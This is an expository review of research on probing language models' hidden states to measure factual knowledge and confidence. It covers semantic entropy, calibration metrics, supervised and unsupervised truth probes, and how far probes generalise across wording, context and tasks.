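# Probing language models' internal representations to measure what they know and how confidently

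## What is measured, and with what instruments

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing, from which it learns many facts. It also produces falsehoods, often in the same fluent and assured prose as its true statements, so the wording of an answer is a poor guide to its reliability. To judge reliability better, some researchers ask the model how sure it is, or ask it the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Others examine the model's internal representations, which are the numbers it computes on its way to an answer. They train small classifiers called probes to predict from these numbers whether the answer will be right.

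Probing requires access to a network's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) anyone can download. Most of these models have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and findings at that scale may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

### From a question to a probability

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the question "What is the capital of Australia?" into about seven tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. At this stage the token "capital" has the same vector in a question about Australia as in one about bank loans.

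The vectors now pass through a stack of layers. The two models that Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, studied each have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A layer has two parts: an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Neither overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, leaving aside some rescaling, the step described by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, comes to

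new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel in which one layer adds information that any later layer can use. A hidden state is the value of the sum at one token position after one layer. For one short question, seven tokens and 32 layers give 224 hidden states, which contain more than 900,000 numbers in total.

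Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden states at "capital" contain nothing about Australia, which comes later in the sentence. Only the last position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, so many researchers probe the hidden states there.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by a matrix to get one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose only three tokens matter, with logits of 4 for "Canberra", 3 for "Sydney" and 2 for "Melbourne". The exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 7.4, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and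 0.09. The difference between the top two logits, called the logit margin, is 1, which makes Canberra about 2.7 times as probable as Sydney.

The software then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower values shift probability towards the most probable token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

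### Being right and being sure

Canberra is the capital of Australia regardless of what a model outputs. Whether a model can produce that answer is a separate question. One correct reply among many attempts is some evidence that it can, but it could also be a lucky guess. How likely the model is to be right is a frequency. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measures it as the fraction of answers sampled at temperature 1 that are correct, so if seven of ten answers are Canberra, the value is 0.7. The model's stated confidence is a separate measure, since the model may add "I am 95% certain" to any of these answers, including a wrong one such as Sydney.

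These measures can disagree. A model whose training text repeated a mistake might answer "Sydney" ten times out of ten when asked for Australia's capital, and report near-certainty each time. A model can also state something false even though it has the relevant fact, because it commits to one token at a time. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". The word "smallest" was plausible, since Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, but it leaves few true ways to finish the sentence. GPT-4 (in its March 2023 version) went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, though it is one of the two largest known. One false sentence is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact.

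Knowledge refers to the facts a model has encoded and can use, while confidence refers to the chance that a particular answer is right. A model can know a great deal and still assign 95% confidence to every answer, and a small model that knows little could in principle be accurate about how little it knows. Kadavath and colleagues similarly distinguish whether an answer is true, which is a question about the world, from whether a particular model will answer correctly, which is a question about the model. They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a classifier trained to predict whether the model will answer correctly may only learn which questions are difficult for anyone.

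Answers also vary for reasons other than ignorance. A model asked ten times to name a city in Australia might give ten different cities and be right every time. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses the standard terms epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the underlying data distribution. Questions with many good answers can also make a model seem to know more than it does. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite integer between 1 and 100. Random numbers in that range would be right about three times in four, so a model could appear to have a 0.75 chance of "knowing" the answer with no idea what a composite number is.

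The formal split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty doesn't match the everyday one very well. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) defines the epistemic part as an average over the models that the training data could support, which is very hard to estimate at billions of parameters. It counts any spread that remains within one model as aleatoric. Under this definition, uncertainty is aleatoric both when a model alternates between Canberra and Sydney as Australia's capital and when it lists various Australian cities, although only the first case reflects a gap in its knowledge. Questions with one accepted answer avoid most of this difficulty, and experiments on factual recall rely on them heavily.

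### Four sources of evidence

**Output probabilities** require no extra computation. However, Azaria and Mitchell note that a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are, so a true sentence about an obscure town can score below a false one about Paris. Asking the model to judge an answer reduces this problem. Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and use the probability of "(A)" as their measure, P(True). Later training can also distort the probabilities. When the same group tested models fine-tuned on human feedback to be helpful and harmless, the probabilities appeared badly miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them.

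**Stated confidence** is the percentage or phrase, such as "fairly confident", that a model generates when asked how sure it is. It can be measured in any chatbot without access to the model's internals. However, the model generates this answer the same way it generates other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the answer matches the model's success rate or its hidden states.

**Sampling agreement** is how closely several sampled answers to one question match in meaning. It is usually summarised as semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced. They group answers that mean the same thing and compute how widely the probability spreads over the groups. Two answers belong together if a second, smaller language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. When the researchers labelled 300 answers by hand, that model's groupings were right 92.7%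 of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

The calculation is short in the version that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use for models that hide their probabilities. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of seven (Canberra), two (Sydney) and one (Melbourne). The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Semantic entropy is the sum, over the groups, of each share times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed:

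−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80.

Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, about 2.30. If all ten answers were worded differently, an entropy over exact strings would also be 2.30, even though the model answered Canberra seven times. The fuller version of the method weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. In Kuhn and colleagues' example, "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, so the entropy is 0.94 over strings and 0.33 over meanings.

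Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently. Ten identical wrong answers score 0, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. The method can also group answers wrongly. In one of their examples, the sampled answers dated the launch of a television service to either "1998" or "1 October 1998", and the method treated the difference in precision as uncertainty. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) presents a variant that groups answers by their distance from one another in a vector space instead of testing whether they imply each other.

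**Probes** take a hidden state and return a score. Researchers train them on labelled examples while the language model stays frozen, and the labels determine what the score means. Azaria and Mitchell labelled statements as true or false. As a baseline, Farquhar and colleagues labelled questions by whether the model had answered them correctly. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses semantic entropy as the training signal, so its probes estimate from a hidden state how much sampled answers would vary. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, also train probes to predict how much answers vary, and they warn against taking such a probe as a sign that the model "knows it is right".

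Labels based on real-world facts don't show whether a model has learned those facts. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false. A model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for judging the sentence true or false, but a probe with only two classes must still classify it as one or the other. A probe score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the model may be uncertain or the probe may be unable to separate the classes.

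Researchers probe a model's hidden states because these may contain information that the output does not show. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers converted intermediate hidden states into token scores and recovered facts that the model had been told not to reveal.

### Two ways to score a measure

A useful measure of confidence should rank right answers above wrong ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Assigning scores at random gives 0.5 on average. Farquhar and colleagues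 report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning.

Halving all five scores in that example would leave the AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on their order. Calibration is how closely the scores match actual accuracy, and the common summary of it is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Kadavath and colleagues use ten equally filled bins, but a simpler example needs only two. If a model gives five answers at 90% confidence and gets three right, the gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If it gives five more at 50% and gets two right, the gap is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The bins are the same size, so the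 ECE is the simple average of the two gaps, 0.2.

If the model instead states 50% for all ten answers, five of which are right, the ECE drops to a perfect 0. But the AUROC, counting ties as half, falls from 0.6 to 0.5 because the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar problem in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. After they calibrated the models' stated confidence, it had a low ECE largely because it stayed close to the average accuracy. A low ECE on its own is therefore little reason to trust a measure. Some studies add the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

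### Where the methods came from

Probes began with image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a simple linear classifier to each of many layers of a trained network. They compared these classifiers to thermometers, which take a reading without influencing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the deepest point they tested. The error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use. Later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than earlier ones, since they receive all of it through those layers. Likewise, a successful probe of a language model shows that information is present and easy to extract at some point in the network, but not whether the network uses it.

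Besides studying P(True), Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models of up to 52 billion parameters to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. This training adjusted the whole network, so P(IK) is not a probe in the strict sense. The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia questions like those in training and 0.606 on a story-completion task it had not trained for.

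A year later Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on the hidden states of two frozen models as they processed 6,084 true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained each classifier on five topics and tested it on a sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2-7b, while prompting OPT-6.7b with a few labelled examples did little better than chance. *LUMOS* (2026) still includes the method as one of several measures. Many of the false statements were easy to detect, however, because they were made by swapping in a random wrong value. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues closely reproduced the original results, then built more plausible false statements and datasets from the models' own answers. They found that the classifiers still had difficulty generalising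 to text the models had generated.

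## Classifiers trained on a single hidden state

### How to build a probe

To build a probe that predicts whether a model's answers are right, researchers first collect questions with known answers, such as the trivia questions in the TriviaQA dataset, and record the model's answer to each. They then use a text-matching rule or a second language model to label each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) follow this procedure in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* and leave out any question the model refuses to answer.

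Next, the researcher chooses a layer and a token position, runs the model over every question and answer, and saves the hidden state at that point. Each answer is now a vector with a label. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts the label from the vector:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w · h is the sum of the hidden state's entries, each multiplied by its weight. Adding b gives a total, which σ converts into p, a number between 0 and 1. For a hidden state of only two numbers, (1, 0.5), with weights (2, −1) and b = 0.5, the total is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so p is 0.88.

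Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise

(1/N) Σ ln(1 + e^(−y(w · h + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where N is the number of examples and y is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first part penalises mistakes. In the example above it comes to 0.13 if the answer was right and 2.13 if it was wrong. The second part keeps the weights small, which matters because a hidden state can have more entries than there are training examples, and an unrestrained probe could simply memorise its training set. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, use this formula on models such as Qwen 2.5 7B, whose hidden states have 3,584 entries. They set λ by cross-validation, which means repeatedly holding back part of the training data to see which value works best.

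The last step is to score the probe on questions it has not seen. The layer and token position should be chosen on separate held-back data, since picking the best of 32 layers on the test questions would inflate the result. Accuracy can vary a good deal between layers. When Servedio and colleagues repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on Llama 2-7b, average accuracy was 73% at the last layer and 83% at layer 16.

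The weights w also define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe's score depends only on how far a hidden state lies along it. Researchers use the term "truth direction" for a vector of this kind. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, which can learn curved boundaries. But Azizian and colleagues cite several later studies in which logistic regression did about as well.

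### What the labels make a probe measure

The researcher supplies the sentences for a classifier that predicts whether a statement is true, and the labels are the same for every model. When the classifier predicts whether an answer is right, the sentences come from the model, so the same question may count as a success for one model and a failure for another. Predicting whether the model's samples will disagree requires no reference answers, only several sampled answers to each question and a measure of their spread.

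Suppose again that a model names Sydney as Australia's capital every time. A perfect probe of the first kind would classify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false, one of the second kind would classify the model's answer as wrong, and one of the third kind would predict complete agreement among the model's answers.

What a probe measures also depends on which token's hidden state it reads. At the last token of the question, the model has not yet written anything, so a probe there can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question right, and cannot distinguish a good answer to that question from a bad one.

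Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1 and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to detect each pattern from a hidden state in the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. Across four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, 0.81 to 0.88 for questions the model got right at least half the time, and only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Each probe had to distinguish one pattern from all the others, which is a different task from separating right answers from wrong ones. Even so, the weakest results were for repeated errors, which sampling agreement also misses.

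### Probing the answer itself

Chat models rarely reply with only the answer. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, a model may write that it is Hartford, an iconic city, and continue for several sentences. Most earlier studies probed the last token of such a reply or of the question. Orgad and colleagues instead probed the exact answer tokens, here "Hartford", which they define as the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct. They used a language model to find these tokens, which adds a step to the method.

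The table gives some of their AUROCs. Winobias tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to without relying on gender stereotypes. The last column is a baseline that uses the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens instead of hidden states.

| Model and task | Probe at end of question | Probe at end of reply | Probe at exact answer | Lowest logit in exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
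| Mistral-7b-instruct, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, maths | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3-8b-instruct, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3-8b-instruct, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3-8b-instruct, maths | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Moving the probe to the answer helped in every row, though on trivia the gain for Llama was only 0.02. How much the probe adds to the logits also varies. On Winobias the logits were close to useless for Mistral and the probe was very good, while on trivia the probe beat Llama's logits by just 0.04. The first column deserves attention too. A probe that has seen only the question already reaches 0.72 to 0.82, so a large part of what these probes detect may be how hard the question is. (Control experiments with text-only baselines,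 covered later, test that possibility directly.)

### More realistic test statements

A probe can also score well because its test is easy. Azaria and Mitchell's random swaps produced sentences such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". A probe could reject many of these sentences because they are unlikely strings of words.

Servedio and colleagues removed that cue using perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigns to a text's tokens. A text whose tokens each had a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, and familiar text has lower perplexity than odd text. For each true sentence, the researchers filled the same template with every alternative value in the dataset and computed the perplexity of each result. If the true sentence was not among the 10% of candidates with the lowest perplexity, they dropped the fact, assuming that the model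 did not know it. Otherwise, they drew a false sentence from those with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one. Many of the selected false sentences had lower perplexity than the true ones.

Probes were somewhat less accurate on these statements. On Llama 2-7b at layer 16, average accuracy was 77% for probes trained on the new statements and 74% for probes trained on the old ones, compared with 83% on the original test. On OPT-6.7b, accuracy at the best layer fell from 71% to about 65%. Some topics had just over a hundred statements, so the figures for individual topics are rough. The averages still suggest that the probes detect something besides improbable wording.

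The second test used statements the models had written. Servedio and colleagues asked each model every TriviaQA question ten times, had GPT-4o mini mark the answers, and kept only the questions the model got right about half the time. They reasoned that a model that alternates between right and wrong answers knows something about the fact. The classifiers' average accuracy at the best layer was 59% for Llama 2-7b and 58% for OPT-6.7b, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adjusting the threshold between "true" and "false" did not help.

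That result seems to conflict with the AUROC of 0.85 that Orgad and colleagues report for the same dataset. The two studies used different models and scored their probes differently, and Servedio and colleagues probed the last token rather than the exact answer. But the choice of questions probably matters most. An ordinary set of trivia questions includes some that are easy for the model and some that it has almost no chance of answering correctly, so a probe can score well by detecting how difficult each question is. Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, so detecting difficulty hardly helped, and the probe had to classify the particular answer. This makes their test unusually hard, but also closer to the case in which a user most needs help.

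### Probes without labels

Every probe described so far depends on someone knowing which statements are true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to remove this requirement because they were concerned about questions that people cannot check and about models that have learned to repeat human mistakes. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They expected few features of a text other than truth to have this property.

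The method starts with yes-or-no questions and turns each into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the hidden state at the end of each. The most obvious difference between the two is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so the method subtracts the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states. It then fits a probe of the usual form, p = σ(w · h + b). The training loss for each pair contains no labels:

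[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always returned 0.5 would meet that condition, so the loss includes a second term that shrinks as one of the two probabilities approaches 0. If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. To answer a question, the method averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which gives 0.85 in the first case. The loss doesn't determine whether a high score means "yes" or "no", and Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy in their evaluation.

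Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on six models and ten datasets. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards one reply. A logistic regression trained on the labels reached 83.7%. When they placed wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They also found that a probe fitted on one task worked on unrelated ones, and suggested that models may represent truth in a way that does not depend on the task.

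Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, objected that consistency under negation does not single out truth. They proved this with a probe that detects only an arbitrary yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it contains the letter z. If f = 1 when the question has the property and f = 0 when it does not, a probe with p(yes) = f and p(no) = 1 − f achieves a perfect score. The first term of the loss is [f − (1 − (1 − f))]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

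The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or even that a linear probe could express them. Training might still find truth in practice, so Farquhar, Varma and colleagues ran experiments, including several on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

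A more natural version introduced a character, Alice, described as an expert whom everyone copies, and inserted her opinion of each review at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's tone. With a model trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat her view several times before the effect was as clear. In a third version, the prompt described only Alice's general attitude, and almost half of the probes still picked up her view on the topic that attitude concerned.

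Plots of the hidden states showed that information about the reviews was still present in the "Banana" and Alice experiments, but it was less prominent than the distraction, and without labels, nothing directs the method toward it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the original method's implicit assumption that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference will be knowledge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also note that a standard statistical technique, which finds the direction of greatest variation among the pairs, does nearly as well as contrast-consistent search. If so, most of that method's performance comes from using pairs of texts rather than from the consistency loss.

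The Alice experiments also raise a problem for labelled probes. Models predict text by many authors, so they need to represent what different people think. A character's beliefs will often match what the model has encoded as fact, so a probe may track either one.

### A third class for statements a model knows nothing about

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept the use of labels but reject three other assumptions behind earlier probes. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single axis, so any statement a probe doesn't classify as true must be false. The second, which they challenge with the Bissau example, is that labels based on real-world facts match what the model has learned. They also doubt the third, that the last token holds the whole signal. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" doesn't become true or false until "Latvia", and in a longer sentence, a signal that appears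 there may not be fully preserved at the end.

Their alternative sorts statements into true, false and neither. For the third class, they invented names that appear in neither the real world nor fiction, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They also compiled true and false statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words.

The method treats each statement as a bag of hidden states, one per token, and assumes that only a few of them are informative. To detect true statements, it first fits a classifier to whole bags, requiring only that some token in each true statement score high and that no token in the others does. It then labels individual tokens, counting as positive those that score near the top and belong to the part of the sentence that determines whether it is true, such as "Latvia". Finally, it fits an ordinary linear classifier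 to the individual tokens. The same steps produce classifiers for statements that are false and for those that are neither, and a softmax combines the three scores into probabilities. Conformal prediction then uses held-back examples to convert the scores into a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and a set with two labels indicates doubt.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the method on 16 open-weight models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two-way probes often classified statements about invented places as true or false with high confidence, even when conformal prediction let them abstain. When asked directly, a model tended to favour one answer. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, chose "false" too often. An ordinary three-way classifier at the last token did about as well as the new method on the kind of statement it had trained on, but worse on other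 kinds and when scoring every token in the sentence.

The directions for "true" and "false" were also not exact opposites. The new method averaged 1.93 on a measure of how many independent directions the pair occupies, where 1 means both lie on the same line and 2 means they are fully independent.

The third class is an improvement for statements about things a model has never come across, but a classifier trained with it may detect something narrower than missing knowledge. "Staakess" is an unfamiliar string, and a classifier could learn to spot unfamiliar strings without any information about what the model knows. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the invented statements need further validation as a stand-in for ignorance. Their true and false labels still come from reference databases, so statements about a real but obscure city that a model has never encountered remain mislabelled.

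### Changes of wording

If a probe detects knowledge, rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should have little effect on the probe's output. Researchers can check this by applying an existing probe to reworded sentences. They can also train a new probe on those sentences to test whether the model's hidden states still separate true from false at all.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated them (and reversed the labels), and machine-translated them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested more than 2,000 probes on four datasets and ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used perplexity to estimate how far each set of rewritten statements was from the models' training text.

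On simple true-or-false statements, probes of Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. It fell as perplexity rose, as it did on the other three datasets. P(True), which prompts the model to judge the statement, declined faster than the probes. The fitted slope of the decline ranged from −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study. AUROC started higher on questions that a model answered correctly in a standard test, but dropped about as quickly.

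Translation and negation do not fit the pattern. Translation barely changed perplexity but lowered the AUROC sharply, so distance from familiar text cannot be the whole explanation. Negation had almost no effect, which is surprising because Levinstein and Herrmann, in a study that Azizian and colleagues review, found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes lost about 20% of their accuracy on negated statements. The results differ because Levinstein and Herrmann applied existing probes to the negated statements, while Haller and colleagues trained new ones. Together, the results suggest that hidden states still separate true negated statements from false ones, but that probes trained on affirmative statements don't detect the difference.

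Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is tied to the surface form of sentences. Some of the decline in probe scores may have another cause, since heavy typos can make a sentence hard for anyone to read and machine translation introduces errors. The researchers also note that several of their changes to the sentences are unlike anything a user would type. If a model does fail to recognise a fact when a name in it is misspelt, the probe's lower score correctly reflects the model's state.

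### Changes of labels and context

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests how a probe changes when the sentences stay the same but the definition of "true" changes. The researchers used the three-way method's datasets and classifier, and added statements from fiction such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabeled one group of statements, either fictional or invented, as true and retrained the probe. They measured the share of real true statements that the first probe classified as true and the second did not.

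That share had a median across 21 models of less than 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. The researchers also ran a version with prompts, in which they placed 100 of the fictional or invented statements before each question and asked the model whether a real true statement was correct. When the prompt contained invented statements about cities, the median model withdrew its "true" verdict on just over half of the statements it had earlier accepted, compared with 27% when the prompt contained fictional ones. A switch to "neither true nor false" counted as a withdrawal.

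The probe experiment changed only the classifier. The model read the same sentences as before, so its hidden states stayed the same. In the prompt experiment, by contrast, the model read 100 strange claims first. The low figures for probes therefore show that a classifier with thousands of weights can fit a new group of statements with little effect on how it classifies the old ones, not that hidden states are more stable than behaviour. Testing whether the model's representation of a fact is stable would require probing the hidden states that follow the misleading prompt.

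Added text changes hidden states considerably. In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions with and without retrieved documents in the prompt, and plotted the last layer's hidden states in two dimensions. The points formed separate groups depending on whether documents were present, and each group mixed right and wrong answers. The researchers conclude that hidden states reflect length and style as well as knowledge, and that adding irrelevant text can mislead a probe.

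A two-dimensional plot mostly shows the largest differences, though, and a probe can use smaller ones. In a more direct test from the same paper, the researchers trained an existing type of hidden-state probe on prompts with documents and tested it on prompts without them, and vice versa. Across three question-answering datasets, the switch clearly hurt the probe in only one of the six tests. Its AUROC was 0.67 when it was trained without documents and tested with them on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 0.78 to 0.82 in the other five tests.

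Wang and colleagues propose replacing hidden states with gradients, which describe how the model's weights would have to change to make a given output more probable. Their method compares the number of independent directions the gradient occupies with the number the hidden states occupy, and trains a classifier on that ratio at every layer. The ratio depends less on input length than the corresponding measure of the hidden states alone. On questions that one model could not answer even with documents, its correlation with length was 0.18, against 0.59 for the hidden-state measure. In the tests with and without documents, the new method scored higher than the older probe in five of six cases, with 0.84 against 0.67 in the worst one. It needs a backward pass through the network for every question, so it takes more computation than an ordinary probe.

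### Changes of task

The hardest test of a probe is whether it works on a different kind of question. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets, including trivia, maths, film reviews and common-sense reasoning, and tested each probe on the other nine. Outside the kind of task they had trained on, the probes rarely did better than a simple baseline that uses only the lowest logit in the answer. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence for a general truth signal, mainly because the baseline accounted for most of the transfer. The researchers also took whichever was larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a probe that was reliably wrong counted as a success.

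Probes did transfer between tasks that draw on similar skills, both among factual recall datasets and among common-sense reasoning datasets. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness, each tied to a skill. They could not explain every case, such as a probe that transferred from trivia to maths but not in the other direction.

Azizian and colleagues looked for the reason in the probes' weights. They trained probes on seven datasets for each of three models with up to 8 billion parameters, and compared the weights by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Probes trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of general-knowledge questions, had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well between the two datasets. Most other pairs had a cosine below 0.5. The weights of probes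 trained on biology questions and mathematical word problems were unlike the rest. Across all pairs, a higher cosine went with better transfer (a correlation of 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation).

Their threshold for calling directions nearly orthogonal, a cosine below 0.5, is loose, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within 0.04 of zero, so even 0.3 would indicate considerable overlap. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) gives stronger evidence of near-orthogonality. It compares the directions that separate right from wrong answers in science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions. In five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, no pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most were below 0.17 in absolute value. In Llama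 3.1 8B, none exceeded 0.10.

A shared direction could exist even if the cosines are small, because many different directions can separate the same two groups of points. Training a probe on one task finds whichever direction suits that task best, even if a more general one would have done nearly as well. Azizian and colleagues therefore trained probes on six tasks at once and tested them on the seventh. This should have favoured a good general direction if one existed, but the probes did substantially worse than ones trained on the seventh task itself. The best weighted combination of the six separate probes also did worse, as did a more complex network that could select among 16 small classifiers for each input.

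Other researchers have found a shared direction. Burns and colleagues reported transfer between unrelated tasks, and Azaria and Mitchell's probes worked on topics that were not in their training data. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued for a linear structure consistent across datasets. They found that training on statements together with their negations improved transfer, although Azizian and colleagues describe the results on unfamiliar data as still suboptimal. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), suggested that truth is represented along more than one axis and built a probe that accounts for whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. In their comparison, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that this probe transferred poorly between statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

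Much of this disagreement comes from what each side counts as a different task. The more favourable results on labelled probes come mainly from short factual statements, where a new dataset means a new subject or a change of grammar. The unfavourable results come mainly from models' own answers to questions that require different skills. Azizian and colleagues' data fit both accounts, since their probes did transfer among sets of general-knowledge questions. It is reasonable to expect a probe trained on one set of trivia questions to work on another, but there is little reason to trust it on arithmetic.

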